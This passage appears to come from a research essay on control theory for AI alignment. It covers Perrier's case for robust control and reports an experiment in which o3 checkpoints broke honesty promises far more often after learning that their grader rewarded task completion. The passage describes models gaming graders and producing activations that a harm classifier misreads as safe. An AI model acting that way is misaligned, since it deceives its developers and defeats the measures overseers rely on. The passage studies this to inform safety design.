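Researchers disagree about how much control theory can help under these conditions. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that it should be central to AI alignment, because tests of particular models generalise poorly and provide no formal guarantees. One objection is that language models are too large and nonlinear for such methods. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control were designed for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. Another objection is Goodhart's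 law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Perrier answers that this problem affects every method based on optimisation, and that robust control can account for attempts to game the measure.

But robust control needs a bound on the error, and nobody has one for a learned measure of harm. Attackers also look for the places where that error is largest. Perrier's worked example avoids this problem by assuming that a model's behaviour is a known linear function of its weights, plus random noise. The case for control theory is stronger when the designer can measure the outcome directly, as with the shopping budget. In that case, h is correct, and only the prediction of its future values can be wrong.

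Training may make a measurement error more harmful, because a model can learn to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and a company leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

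Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A copy from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the model became much more sensitive during the run to what it believed its grader rewarded.

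Højmark and colleagues explain that training may not correct this because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for a good score behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' aims, and so earns the same reward. The experiment did not use a harm penalty, so it is only indirect evidence about safety training. But a cost model is also a grader, and a model that has learned to aim for a good score from it may lower measured harm without lowering actual harm.

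BarrierSteer avoids this pressure because it never trains the language model against h. Penalising the filter's corrections during training, which worked well for robots, would bring the pressure back. A robot can reduce such a penalty only by changing how it moves, because its h is a measured distance. A language model could instead produce activations that h wrongly classifies as safe.
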